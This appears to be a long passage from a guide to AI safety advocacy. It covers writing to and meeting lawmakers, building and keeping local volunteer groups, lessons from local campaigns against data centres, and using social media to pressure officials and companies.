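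3. Explain in two or three sentences of your own why you care. If you are afraid that people will lose control of AI, write that, or the staffer may file your message with complaints about chatbots.
4. End with a question that a standard reply can't answer, such as how she plans to vote.
5. Don't let AI write it. As AI-written messages fill inboxes, a fluent email will tell an office less and less about how much the sender cares. 80,000 Hours expects calls and visits to stand out more for the same reason. Using AI to find the bill number is harmless if you check it.
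6. Ring if the vote is only days away. A nervous call of 30 seconds is fine, and the callers in Michigan said hardly more than that.
7. Write again after the vote to thank her or to ask for her reasons.

A group that organises messages should give supporters facts and a deadline, then let them write in their own words. It can check ten messages at random. If they are too similar to tell who wrote which, the office will probably treat them as one form letter. If the office sends everyone the same polite reply, the group should switch to calls or ask for a meeting.

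### Meeting a lawmaker

1. *Prepare.* Look up what she has said about AI, which committees she sits on and how to pronounce her name. Accept a meeting with a staffer if that is the offer.
2. *Bring a constituent,* such as the nurse from the last section, as well as an expert.
3. *Assume no knowledge of AI.* Drop the jargon and use arguments that she could repeat to a colleague the next day. If she can't explain why she supports the bill, she won't defend it.
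4. *Make the request early.* Halfway through one of García Martínez's briefings, a lawmaker stopped her to ask what he could actually do about the problem. She now mentions the next steps much sooner.
5. *Know what you can give up.* The group might accept audits every two years instead of every year, but not auditors whom the companies choose.
6. *Make the same case to both parties.* Lawmakers compare notes.
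7. *Take the coffee.* García Martínez once declined an MP's offer because the queue was long, and her colleague later told her that people who rush through their talking points seem to be selling something. An experiment that Camp and colleagues cite points the same way, since lobbyists in it won over legislative staff at dinner but not in the capitol. Check the rules on gifts before paying for anyone's meal.
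8. *Ask who else you should talk to,* then send a one-page summary and the text of the request the same day.

Lawmakers are polite, so a group can't infer support from a pleasant meeting. García Martínez looks for actions that require some commitment, such as signing, introducing a colleague or hosting an event. If ten meetings in a row produce only thanks, the group should change its request or the people it sends.

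## Starting a local group and keeping its members

In Michigan, about 22 phone calls from constituents were enough to win over some state legislators. A local group's main job is to find people who will make those calls and get them to call again when the next bill comes up. Most AI safety groups are too young to show what keeps volunteers coming back, so the best evidence comes from American campaigns on the environment and health care.

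### Mobilising and organising

Hahrie Han, a political scientist, spent two years comparing twelve local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors who wanted health reform. She matched the chapters in six pairs. The two chapters in a pair worked on the same issue in similar places and attracted similar people, but one got its members to do far more. Han told Good Authority that she wanted to isolate the things a chapter can control.

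Han distinguishes two ways of working with volunteers. Mobilising gets many people to act once, without trying to develop their skills. A chapter might email a petition to 2,000 supporters. Organising trains people to lead others over time. An organiser would ask one of the 2,000 to run a petition stall, show her how, and talk to her afterwards about what went wrong. Han also describes lone wolves, who do neither and try to win with information, for example by writing a legal brief. Transformer describes AI safety as a field that preferred long blog posts and closed-door meetings, which suggests it has had plenty of lone wolves.

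The most active chapters both mobilised and organised. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary of Han's 2014 book, quotes her as saying that all three of the active environmental chapters also held events that combined politics with socialising, such as dinners and bike rides, while none of the three less active ones did. At one phone-calling evening, volunteers spent up to half an hour having snacks before they started calling, and a man who finished his list early stayed to keep his friends company.

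Busy chapters also let members plan events instead of just attending them. A staff member in a quiet chapter tried to make things easy for volunteers by giving them detailed instructions, which left them nothing to decide. Every chapter had standing committees, where a volunteer could sit for months without a clear purpose, but two of the busy chapters also put people into campaign teams with a goal and an end date.

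Twelve chapters are too few to prove much, and some of these habits may be results of success rather than causes of it. Han notes that the quiet chapters held fewer social events partly because too few people would have come. A group of four that starts a monthly dinner may not attract anyone new.

### Does personal contact raise activism?

*The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reported three field experiments with a health reform organisation that tested part of this. Each compared a standard request with one that responded to the person who received it.

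In the first experiment, the organisation emailed its members a pledge to sign. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that Han randomly divided 3,750 members into three groups. Of those who got the standard email, 3.7% signed. Adding a paragraph that thanked members for sharing their views in the past raised this to 8.9%, and quoting a member's own words from an earlier survey raised it to 11.0%. If the groups were equal in size, those rates equal about 46, 111 and 138 signatures.

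In the second experiment, new members were asked by email to recruit three other people. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* reports that those whose email mentioned that they had just joined were three times as likely to do it.

In the third, callers invited people who had been to one event to come to another. Some callers first asked how the last event had gone and what the person had got out of it. Magee reports attendance of 1.4% after the ordinary call and 11.0% after the longer one, while Commons Library reports 12.5% and 42%. These may be percentages of different groups, such as everyone on the list and everyone who answered the phone. Both sources show a large increase, but neither gives a reliable figure for predicting how many people will come to a group's event.

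Two of the three experiments changed only a few lines in an email, which involves far less personal contact than a relationship does. This made the Commons Library writer uneasy, and they worried that campaigners would use the results as tricks. Each experiment also measured only one action, soon after the request. The experiments give good reason to think that personal contact gets people to take the next action, but the claim that it keeps them involved for years still depends on the twelve chapters.

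Personal contact does not always make members more active. *Mobilizing party activism* describes an experiment in which the Swiss Social Democrats phoned randomly chosen members and strong supporters before the 2015 elections in the canton of Ticino. The calls had no effect on how much campaigning people said they did, or on whether they tried to involve friends and relatives. Party members hear from their party constantly at election time, so one more call may add little. A call might matter more to a new volunteer who has heard nothing for a month after signing up.

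Some encouragement can reduce effort. Hensel, Hermle and colleagues (2018) told randomly chosen canvassers for a European party how much their colleagues planned to do. Those who learned that their colleagues planned to do more than expected did significantly less themselves. *Political activists are not driven by instrumental motives* found that telling activists canvassing works didn't make them canvass more. An organiser who opens a meeting with news of hundreds of sign-ups may give people a reason to skip the next one. She would do better to give each person a job that won't get done otherwise.

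### From one person to a working group

Suppose that a librarian in the state senator's district wants her to vote for the audit bill and knows nobody else who does.

1. *Find a first core.* Three to five people are enough. PauseAI's guide for local organisers recommends finding a partner first, then asking friends, classmates and colleagues. Conviction matters less than one might think. In 1964, students applied to spend a dangerous summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared those who went with those who withdrew, and found that friends in the project and earlier experience of organising separated the two groups better than strength of belief did. Friends do tend to resemble each other, though. Transformer described the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. If the librarian's first four recruits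 all work in software, she should look for the fifth at a union branch or a church.

2. *Choose one target and one demand.* The target is the senator, and the demand is her vote in committee on 12 March. A group that wants to "raise awareness" can't tell a newcomer what to do on Tuesday.

3. *Hold a regular meeting.* An hour every two weeks, in the same room, is plenty. Members start with what they have done since last time and finish by saying what each will do before the next one. Then they go for a drink. Libraries and churches often lend rooms for nothing. Send directions to the room as well as the street address, because PauseAI has found that a surprising number of newcomers give up when they can't find the right table.

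4. *Give each member a task.* Talk to every newcomer alone within a week and ask what she likes doing. PauseAI suggests dividing the work between someone who deals with newspapers, someone who visits other organisations, someone who handles lawmakers' offices and someone who plans events. Say what the task should achieve and let her decide how.

5. *Train a second leader.* Ask someone to chair the third meeting, and discuss it with him afterwards. Some PauseAI groups have died because one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to each new city, helps to run the first event, and then keeps in touch through a monthly call so that the group can survive losing its founder. The librarian can test her own group by missing a meeting on purpose.

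6. *Review.* Every three months, ask what the senator has done and who has stopped coming. Ring the people who stopped. Their reasons are usually more useful than those of the people who stayed.

The first invitation needs careful wording. Magee describes experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Warnings that it would threaten people's health or food made readers more concerned, but 13% to 15% fewer of them signed a petition. People may likewise agree with a frightening message about AI but be less willing to volunteer. They seem to respond better to a person than to a set of facts. In a street experiment that Han published in 2009, 68% of people gave to a clean-water campaign when the fundraiser mentioned a lake from her own childhood, compared with 49% who heard only the standard appeal. Only 166 people took part, but the librarian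 loses nothing by starting with why she founded the group.

Giving volunteers a lot of freedom within a few firm rules would suit an AI safety group, even one that worries about its reputation. The rules might be no threats, no invented facts and no speaking for the group without asking. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* describes an Australian campaign that gave its volunteers similar freedom. In 2013, Voice for Indi set out to replace the member of parliament for a rural seat. About 50 conversations around kitchen tables brought in almost 500 residents. Volunteers signed a short statement of values and could then do nearly anything they liked, and their candidate won. This was one campaign, with a popular candidate and an election date, so the method may deserve only part of the credit.

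### Working through PauseAI's sample plan

PauseAI's guide includes a plan for an American group that wants its representative and two senators to publicly support a treaty halting frontier AI development. The group would publish 10 op-eds and letters to the editor in local papers, get constituents to make 50 calls and send 50 letters to the three offices, hold events that reporters might cover, and meet with the offices.

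The work would take about 75 hours, not counting events and meetings, so six members who each give three hours a week could finish it in a month. This estimate assumes that two of the ten newspaper pieces are op-eds that take ten hours each and the other eight are letters to the editor that take two hours each. It also allows 15 minutes for each call and half an hour for each letter to Congress.

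Finding enough people is harder. An office learns more about its district from 50 constituents than from six who each call eight times, so the group has to reach well beyond its own members. PauseAI suggests holding a public evening with a short talk, after which everyone writes a letter by hand and the group supplies the stamps. Two evenings with 25 people each would produce all 50 letters, and a few of the writers might join the group.

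PauseAI acknowledges that the plan's main assumption is that officials respond more to highly visible causes with substantial public pressure behind them. Bergan's experiments and the Big Ask climate campaign are fairly good evidence that officials respond to public pressure. Even a few people can get attention on a subject that nobody else raises. In Tasmania, a single letter from a PauseAI volunteer led an MP to offer a meeting.

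There is much less evidence that visibility helps. The Michigan callers spoke to legislators' offices in private, and no experiment has shown that op-eds or protests would have made their calls work better. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Private callers can show at least commitment, and perhaps all four if enough people call.

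The plan also divides its calls among three offices, so each would get only about 17. In Michigan, 22 calls reached a single state legislator within two weeks, with a bill on the way. A member of the US House represents about eight times as many people as a Michigan state representative, and a senator usually represents many more. The sample plan isn't tied to a vote or deadline. If the group took six months to make the calls, each office would get less than one a week, and the staffer who logs them would see no pattern.

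Support for a treaty is also hard to get, because a politician can avoid giving it by doing nothing. In that respect, it is more like the supportive tweets that lobbyists failed to get from state legislators than like a vote.

A better version of the sample plan would aim all 50 calls at one office in the two weeks before a hearing or a vote. PauseAI US has worked this way, timing letter-writing workshops for the hearings on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The group would ask for something the representative can do that month, such as cosponsoring an audit bill, and raise the treaty once she has agreed to something. It would also set a target for what she does, because the sample plan's targets cover only the group's own activity, and the group could meet them all while she did nothing.

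### Teams that can run without staff

Humans in Control pays staff to do what the librarian does in her evenings, until the volunteers they train can lead teams themselves. In August 2026 its founder, Vael Gates, handed it over to Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and has worked on presidential campaigns. Humans in Control is focusing on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can go to events and ask candidates what they would do about AI.

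Barack Obama's campaigns are the best-known example of this kind of organising. Han told Good Authority that in 2012, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams and brought in 2.2 million people. That is about 73 volunteers for every leader, far more than paid staff could have looked after. But those volunteers had a candidate they admired and a date when the work would end. A campaign for an international agreement has neither, although Humans in Control has a deadline because it has attached itself to the primaries.

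The organization also says that forming teams and giving talks in several states shows only that people are willing to take part. It says the more important test is whether they stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that continue without close staff direction. In its announcement after the change of director, it said it was too early to tell whether they would.

The test would be stricter if it used a number. Staff could stop prompting a team for six weeks and count the meetings it holds. The same idea applies to the group's day of action on 14 November, "AI Reality Check", for which it asked volunteers across the country to host a presentation on AI risks. A large audience that day would show that the group can mobilise people, but the measure of organising would be how many hosts hold a second event in the new year without a call from head office.

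### Registered members and active ones

Published counts of the movement mostly describe where it exists, and those cited here don't show how many people are active in PauseAI in a given month. Shaastra's *Pause you leap* reports that PauseAI has chapters in 15 countries, and da Rui and Fournes write of thousands of supporters and volunteers. Twelve national groups took part in PauseAI's first coordinated campaign in early 2026, which suggests that most of its chapters can act when the central organisation asks. The size of the London march that February is a poor guide to PauseAI's own activity, because several organisations had called it.

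A local group might have 140 people in its chat, 12 who completed a task in the past 30 days and 2 who led something. The 12 are its active members, and an organizer planning calls to a senator should use that number rather than 140.

Keeping members often does more to increase a group's active membership than finding new ones. If a group gains 10 active members a month and loses half of its existing ones, it will level off at about 20. Doubling recruitment would raise that to 40, but keeping four-fifths of members each month would raise it to 50 without extra recruitment. Groups against local data centres have an advantage here, because their members see the building site every day and remember why they joined. An AI safety group has to supply its own reminders. PauseAI advises holding social events, giving people work they enjoy and recruiting steadily all year, since some volunteers will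 always leave.

### How groups fail

Volunteers can exhaust themselves on the first step. A founder of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours on a first cold email to a politician. The group now shares sample emails, compares the replies they get, and tells newcomers that the main point is to make contact at all. Members should still put the samples into their own words. An early sign of trouble is a member who is still working on the same letter after two meetings. The best remedy is to sit with her until she sends it.

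The same volunteer's first meeting went badly. The MP's staffer said that AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer had no answer ready and left demoralised. PauseAI Australia now offers to send an experienced member along or to talk the meeting through afterwards. A group can check whether a volunteer is prepared by asking her the day before what she will request and what she will say if the answer is no. If she hesitates, the group should rehearse with her that evening.

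New members may also care more about other issues than about extinction. A maths teacher who helped to found PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other harms or grievances. When his group talks to politicians and journalists, it focuses on extinction and returns to it if other subjects come up. But one person at the London march complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. An organiser can learn early what newcomers care about by asking each of them why they came and writing down the answer. Someone who came because of jobs may be an excellent advocate for an audit bill. Their different motive becomes a problem only if the group hides its larger aim from them, or if that aim changes because nobody defends it.

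Money is scarce even for the central organisation. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI would run out of funds in October, and a large donation then covered about two more months. PauseAI Australia said its volunteers would carry on regardless, and a local group should be able to do the same. A chapter can check whether it could by listing everything it gets from the national office and noting what it couldn't replace within a week. If that office stops answering newcomers' emails, the chapter should start replying to them itself.

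Quarrels between national organisations also reach local volunteers. An older version of PauseAI's website listed PauseAI US among its national chapters, although the two were formally independent. By 2026 they had parted on bad terms. Da Rui and Fournes, giving PauseAI's side, say only that PauseAI US is a distinct organisation with a different leadership and approach. A critic from the AI safety field replied that this played down how close the two had been. He also accused PauseAI US's executive director, Holly Elmore, of making personal attacks on him and others online, and complained that neither organisation would stand up to her. A PauseAI US staff member defended her, saying that she confronts people who join AI companies because she thinks it is wrong to work there. He said that he agrees with her, and that the organisation's priority is getting volunteers into meetings with congressional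 offices.

Few outsiders can tell the two names apart, so each organisation's conduct affects the other's reputation. In a local group, the first sign of such a split is often that members spend part of a meeting explaining or apologising for something head office posted. By then it is late to settle who owns what. PauseAI can already withdraw its name from a chapter, and it is setting up shared websites and social media accounts that it could withdraw too. That protects the name, but a chapter that leaves could suddenly lose touch with its own members. The librarian should agree in writing, while everyone is still friendly, who controls the chat group and the bank account, and ask members for permission to keep their phone numbers on her own list.

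## Local campaigns against data centres as a test of local organising

Residents who oppose data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models, have been running groups like the librarian's for several years. They have won and lost often enough for outsiders to compare results, which isn't yet possible for AI safety groups. Each campaign opposes a named project that a local body, such as a town council or county board, can usually refuse. The body votes on a known date, and a year later anyone can visit the site to see whether there is a building on it.

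Few of these residents are campaigning about losing control of AI. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists their common complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and lost green space. The results of their campaigns are therefore better evidence about local organising than about any message on AI risk.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

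Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, compiles its figures from local news, government filings, petitions and official statements. It had found 142 opposition groups in 24 states by March 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the project counted 843 groups in 49 states by mid-2026. The article also gives the totals for the first half of that year, while Fortune (2026) cites the project's analyst Miquel Vila for 2025.

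Two other trackers, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count only cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) report Heatmap Pro's figures, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's.

| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
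|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | at least 25 | not given |
| January to September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | not given | at least $260 billion |
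| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It calls a project delayed when opposition, a lawsuit or a long review has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The delayed category is very broad. In the first report, which covered about two years, it accounted for $46 billion of the $64 billion and included projects in Fort Worth, Texas, and Powhatan County, Virginia, whose developers had already won the main votes.

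The blocked category has a problem too. A single project in Arizona accounts for $14 billion of its $18 billion. The developer, Tract, withdrew that project in May 2024, but three months later announced a similar one in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so it still counts the first one as blocked.

Heatmap Pro's count is stricter but still shows a steep rise. Cancellations went from 6 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, when opponents contested at least 99 of 770 planned projects. That is about one cancellation for every four contested projects, and the ratio rose to about one in two in the first nine months of 2026. The dollar figures are much less reliable, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. For July to September 2026, Heatmap Pro's total was about $130 billion, twice Relae's.

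Developers also drop projects for reasons unrelated to local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 to be late or never open, and that it blamed limited power and scarce grid equipment as well as opposition. CIO Dive reports that long queues for grid connections turned developers away from new projects in late 2025. A developer that can't find a tenant or a loan may also be happy to let residents take the credit for its withdrawal.

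Formal refusals are stronger evidence than withdrawals that local campaigns work. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in Relae's count, seven by denying permission and four by banning data centres through zoning. The developers of the other five withdrew.

### Peculiar and Fort Worth

Small groups of residents usually write letters and speak at public meetings. Two campaigns in 2024 used the same complaints and got opposite results.

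In Peculiar, Missouri, Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar and objected to the noise, the look of the buildings and the effect on house prices. They began pressing the city's elected Board of Aldermen in June, and in August the board sent the proposal back to the planning committee. On 3 October, about four months into the campaign, the planning commission announced an ordinance that removed data centres from the city's zoning rules, which left Diode with no way to build there.

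In Fort Worth, residents opposed a $750 million campus because of traffic, noise and light pollution. On 11 July the city's Zoning Commission narrowly sided with them. But the commission only makes recommendations, and on 12 September the City Council approved the zoning. The developer still needed approval for its site plan and had to satisfy the city's water rules, and opponents promised to fight on both of these narrower points.

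The Fort Worth group had persuaded a body that didn't have the final vote, while the Peculiar group had the elected board on its side before the planners acted. Peculiar's small size probably helped too, since a few hundred angry people are a large share of its voters but a tiny share of Fort Worth's. Two cases can't show which factor mattered more, but a group can find out who has the final vote before its first meeting.

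### Lawsuits, elections and deals

A local campaign that loses a vote can still win if it can afford to stay in court. Officials in Prince William County, Virginia, approved the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion development beside a Civil War battlefield, despite fierce opposition. Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025) describes how a residents' group there had joined the Sierra Club, the National Parks Conservation Association and others to form a statewide coalition. Opponents filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. QTS, one of the two developers, eventually abandoned its plans, apparently because of a legal dispute over a newspaper notice, according to Tom's Hardware.

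The community in Saline, Michigan, refused a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks, as Fortune reported. Developers are also suing over local refusals and have started to win, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A small town with a part-time lawyer may not be able to defend in court a decision that its residents worked hard to get.

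Residents can also replace officials who support a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it the next month. This tactic works best in small places. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

Amazon gave up plans for four data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres supply about 39% of the county's budget. It had paid $427 million for a former university campus and filed the plans in July 2026. One county supervisor vowed to fight them at every step, residents objected, and by September the board's chair was meeting the company about what the zoning allowed. In October Amazon promised never to build data centres on the land, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026).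 It also gave the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. In return it can redevelop most of the site for homes and other uses, so officials could offer Amazon other ways to use the land as well as threaten to oppose the data centres.

Seattle's opponents moved fastest because they had built a network in the autumn of 2025, before plans for large data centres emerged. The network then produced more than 96,000 emails to the City Council, which unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on 9 June 2026, according to Waging Nonviolence (2026). One campaigner said council members ended up competing to be the one who made the moratorium happen.

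*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), by the industry adviser Carbon Direct, looked at 46 cancelled or stalled projects and criticised developers for reacting to complaints and negotiating community benefits late. But it examined only projects that ran into trouble, and developers who got their permits may have made the same mistakes.

### What an AI safety group can copy

Delay helps data centre opponents because a developer usually needs permission to build. AI safety groups almost entirely lack this advantage, since an AI company mostly needs no permission to train a more powerful model and benefits from every month that regulation is delayed. If the audit bill stalls in committee, the senator's constituents have lost. The industry's lobbyists are in the same position as the residents of Peculiar, because they only have to block a proposal.

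A developer also loses less by giving in than an AI company would. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that cancellations typically come while a company is still acquiring land or seeking planning approval, before it has built anything. The company can then try the next county. An AI company that accepts a binding halt on its most advanced models gives up the core of its business, and it cannot move elsewhere if the halt is international, so it will fight much harder.

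The aldermen in Peculiar answer to the people who would have heard the data centre's noise. But if people lose control of an AI system, the harm won't be confined to one senator's district, so none of her constituents has a special claim on her attention. A treaty is even harder to win through local campaigns, because no local body can grant or refuse it.

The audit bill does have a name, a committee and a date, and the senator has voters who can call her. The librarian's group can copy Seattle by collecting phone numbers months before the hearing. It can also avoid Fort Worth's mistake by checking whether the committee's vote decides the outcome.

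### The argument over an alliance

Some AI safety campaigners want to join forces with groups opposing data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. He thinks hundreds of people will protest over jobs, children and data centres, but not over extinction. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* does not consider a moratorium on data centres good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for a say in a stronger anti-AI bloc.

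The number of groups opposing data centres makes the cause attractive to AI safety campaigners. More than 520 organisations signed a letter to Congress in June 2026 calling for a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would link the two causes by halting construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, as AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* explains. The bill has made little progress so far, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

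But the existence of many local groups doesn't mean they can be mobilised together. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the movement as a series of separate fights that looks unified only from a distance. Techstrong.it reported that some rallies on a national day of protest in July 2026 drew only a dozen people.

Opponents of an alliance fear that the warning about losing control of AI would disappear. Leicht told Transformer that the demands that rally a crowd, such as data centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. Residents' own comments give him some support. *The Infrastructure Divide (2026)* sorted Reddit posts against data centres by theme and found that 34% were about secrecy, disputed approvals and strain on the grid. Andy Masley, a blogger who rebuts exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact but worries about advanced AI, points to a Heatmap poll in which people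 explained their opposition in their own words. Very few mentioned anything like AI safety.

Some potential allies would prefer that campaigns leave out warnings about superintelligence. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) urges organisers to campaign against the concentration of corporate wealth and power and to drop "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". If a safety group joined a coalition on those terms, its volunteers would be working for another group's cause.

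Masley also worries that politicians would treat a ban on data centres as a substitute for regulating AI models. If voters come to see a ban as the toughest position on AI, a governor can pass one and take the credit. Anyone who then proposes rules for the models would seem to be asking for an unnecessary second AI bill. He says he is unsure about this, and the public might well get both the ban and the rules.

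His claim that blocked sites mostly move is better supported. Tract's return to Arizona is an example. He says companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere.

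Bans have spread, though. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* reports that nine states with 41% of the country's planned capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. If each one-year ban delayed AI by 10 hours, nine would delay it by less than four days. Tripling that estimate to account for these states' disproportionate share of planned sites gives about 11 days.

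Construction figures also suggest that the opposition hasn't yet slowed the industry much. Using satellite images, Cleanview found that developers started building twice as much capacity in the past 12 months as in the 12 months before. Starts fell by 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026, then rose in October to their second-highest monthly level on record.

Blocking data centres one at a time is therefore a poor way to slow the most advanced AI. This is a reason not to adopt the demand, but campaigners can still work with the people who make it. Many of them distrust companies that keep plans secret, and an audit bill would force AI companies to disclose information about their models. The librarian could go to a zoning hearing, listen, and afterwards ask 50 people to ring the senator about the bill. If 15 of them do, she has found allies, and even if only two do, she has lost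 just an evening. She should be open that her main worry is losing control of AI. She shouldn't repeat a claim about water that she hasn't checked, because she will want them to believe her about the models.

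## Using social media to put pressure on companies and lawmakers

A town council can't block an AI company's next model the way the residents of Peculiar could block a data centre. Campaigners therefore often turn to social media, where they can at least publicly embarrass a company or worry a politician.

AI safety campaigns use social media for three purposes: to inform people who have never heard of the danger, to show decision-makers that many people care, and to threaten a company's reputation or sales. Each purpose needs its own measure of success, and view counts aren't the right measure for any of them. An informative video has worked if viewers know or do something different a week later. Mass posting or a petition has worked if the lawmaker acts, and a boycott has worked if the company changes what people complained about.

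### Informing people through creators

Small organisations reach very few people by themselves. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Safety groups therefore approach science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

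It is much harder to tell how many viewers went on to contact lawmakers. Miotti counts 14 videos with creators and more than 30,000 people who contacted lawmakers through ControlAI's tools, sending about five messages each, but he doesn't say how many of those people had seen the videos. Even if all 30,000 had come from the two most popular videos, fewer than one view in 100 would have led someone to contact a lawmaker. The real share is probably much lower, because ControlAI also finds supporters in other ways.

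Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by the minutes people watched per dollar spent. They weighted those minutes by how influential the audience was, how faithfully the video conveyed its message, and how important they thought the message was. This is better than counting views because a clip that people abandon after ten seconds gets less credit. But the weights are Abramovitch and Chen's own judgements, and doubling one of them doubles a channel's score. The measure also leaves out what viewers do after watching.

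To estimate the cost of each message to a lawmaker, a group needs a conversion rate, the share of people who take a step when asked. In an invented example, a sponsorship costs $40,000 and the video gets 1.8 million views. If one view in 1,000 leads to a message, the group pays about $22 per message. If one in 20,000 does, it pays about $444. Nobody has published this rate, but a group could measure it cheaply by giving each video its own link.

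In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's video never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, so viewers would have to visit a website to hear the argument. Others replied that people respond better when the emotion comes first, and that an absence of advertising suggests that few people care. Either side could be right, and MIRI could find out by showing the video to a few hundred people who have never heard of it and asking them a day later what it was about.

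### Why public complaints worked in China

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) is the best experiment on social media pressure. It covered 24,620 polluting plants in China, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Sensors at each plant sent hourly readings to the government, and anyone could look them up online. Regulators could already see which plants broke emissions limits, yet a third of the plants had done so in 2019.

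The researchers randomly assigned each plant to public complaints, private complaints or none. From May to December 2020, they checked the readings every day. When a plant in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted about it on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental regulator. For plants in the private group, a volunteer made a similar complaint privately, by direct message, on a government website, through a hotline or in a phone call to the firm. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints, which took less than five minutes each on average.

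Private complaints reduced violations by about 24% and public ones by about 62%, compared with plants that got no complaints. Sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 12% at the plants that got public complaints. Emissions at other plants showed no clear rise, so regulators didn't seem to be neglecting them as a result.

Public complaints did more because local officials were afraid of unrest. Their superiors wanted economic growth, which meant going easy on important firms, but a pollution protest could end an official's career, and a public post was a sign that one might form. To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues hired a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Regulators were about 40% more likely to reply to the promoted posts and about 65% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant.

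The firms don't seem to have worried much about their reputations. Those that made finished goods, and so might care more about their public image, responded no more than the others. Complying was also cheap, since most large plants already had the necessary equipment and had been switching it off to save energy.

I would not expect tagging an AI company in angry posts to produce anything close to a 62% improvement. The Chinese plants had broken a numerical limit, anyone could check the reading, and an official nearby could punish them. A company that trains a more dangerous model usually breaks no law, outsiders can't measure the danger, and slowing down would cost the company far more than an electricity bill.

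The result should carry over better where an official does have power over the company. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Most attorneys general are elected, and laws such as California's give them safety rules to enforce. The nearest American equivalent of the Weibo complaints is a post to an attorney general that identifies the rule a company has broken and links to the proof.

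### Whom to address in public and whom in private

A campaign that wants signatures should message people privately, the opposite of what worked in China. *When Treatments Are Tweets* (Coppock, Guess and Ternovski, 2016) reports two field experiments on people who followed an advocacy organisation on Twitter. Private messages asking them to sign a petition worked very well, while public tweets had no effect. It made no difference whether the message addressed people as followers or as organisers.

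This difference makes sense because a regulator worries about a public post that other people can see, while a supporter can ignore a post that asks nobody in particular. The second Twitter experiment also found that when people who got a private message tweeted the petition, their followers became more likely to sign. A group that wants its supporters to post should ask them individually.

There is some evidence that lawmakers notice what people post about. In *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, Barberá and colleagues (2019) analysed tweets by members of Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014 to see whose attention to an issue shifted first. Politicians followed the public more often than they led it, even after accounting for news coverage. They also responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

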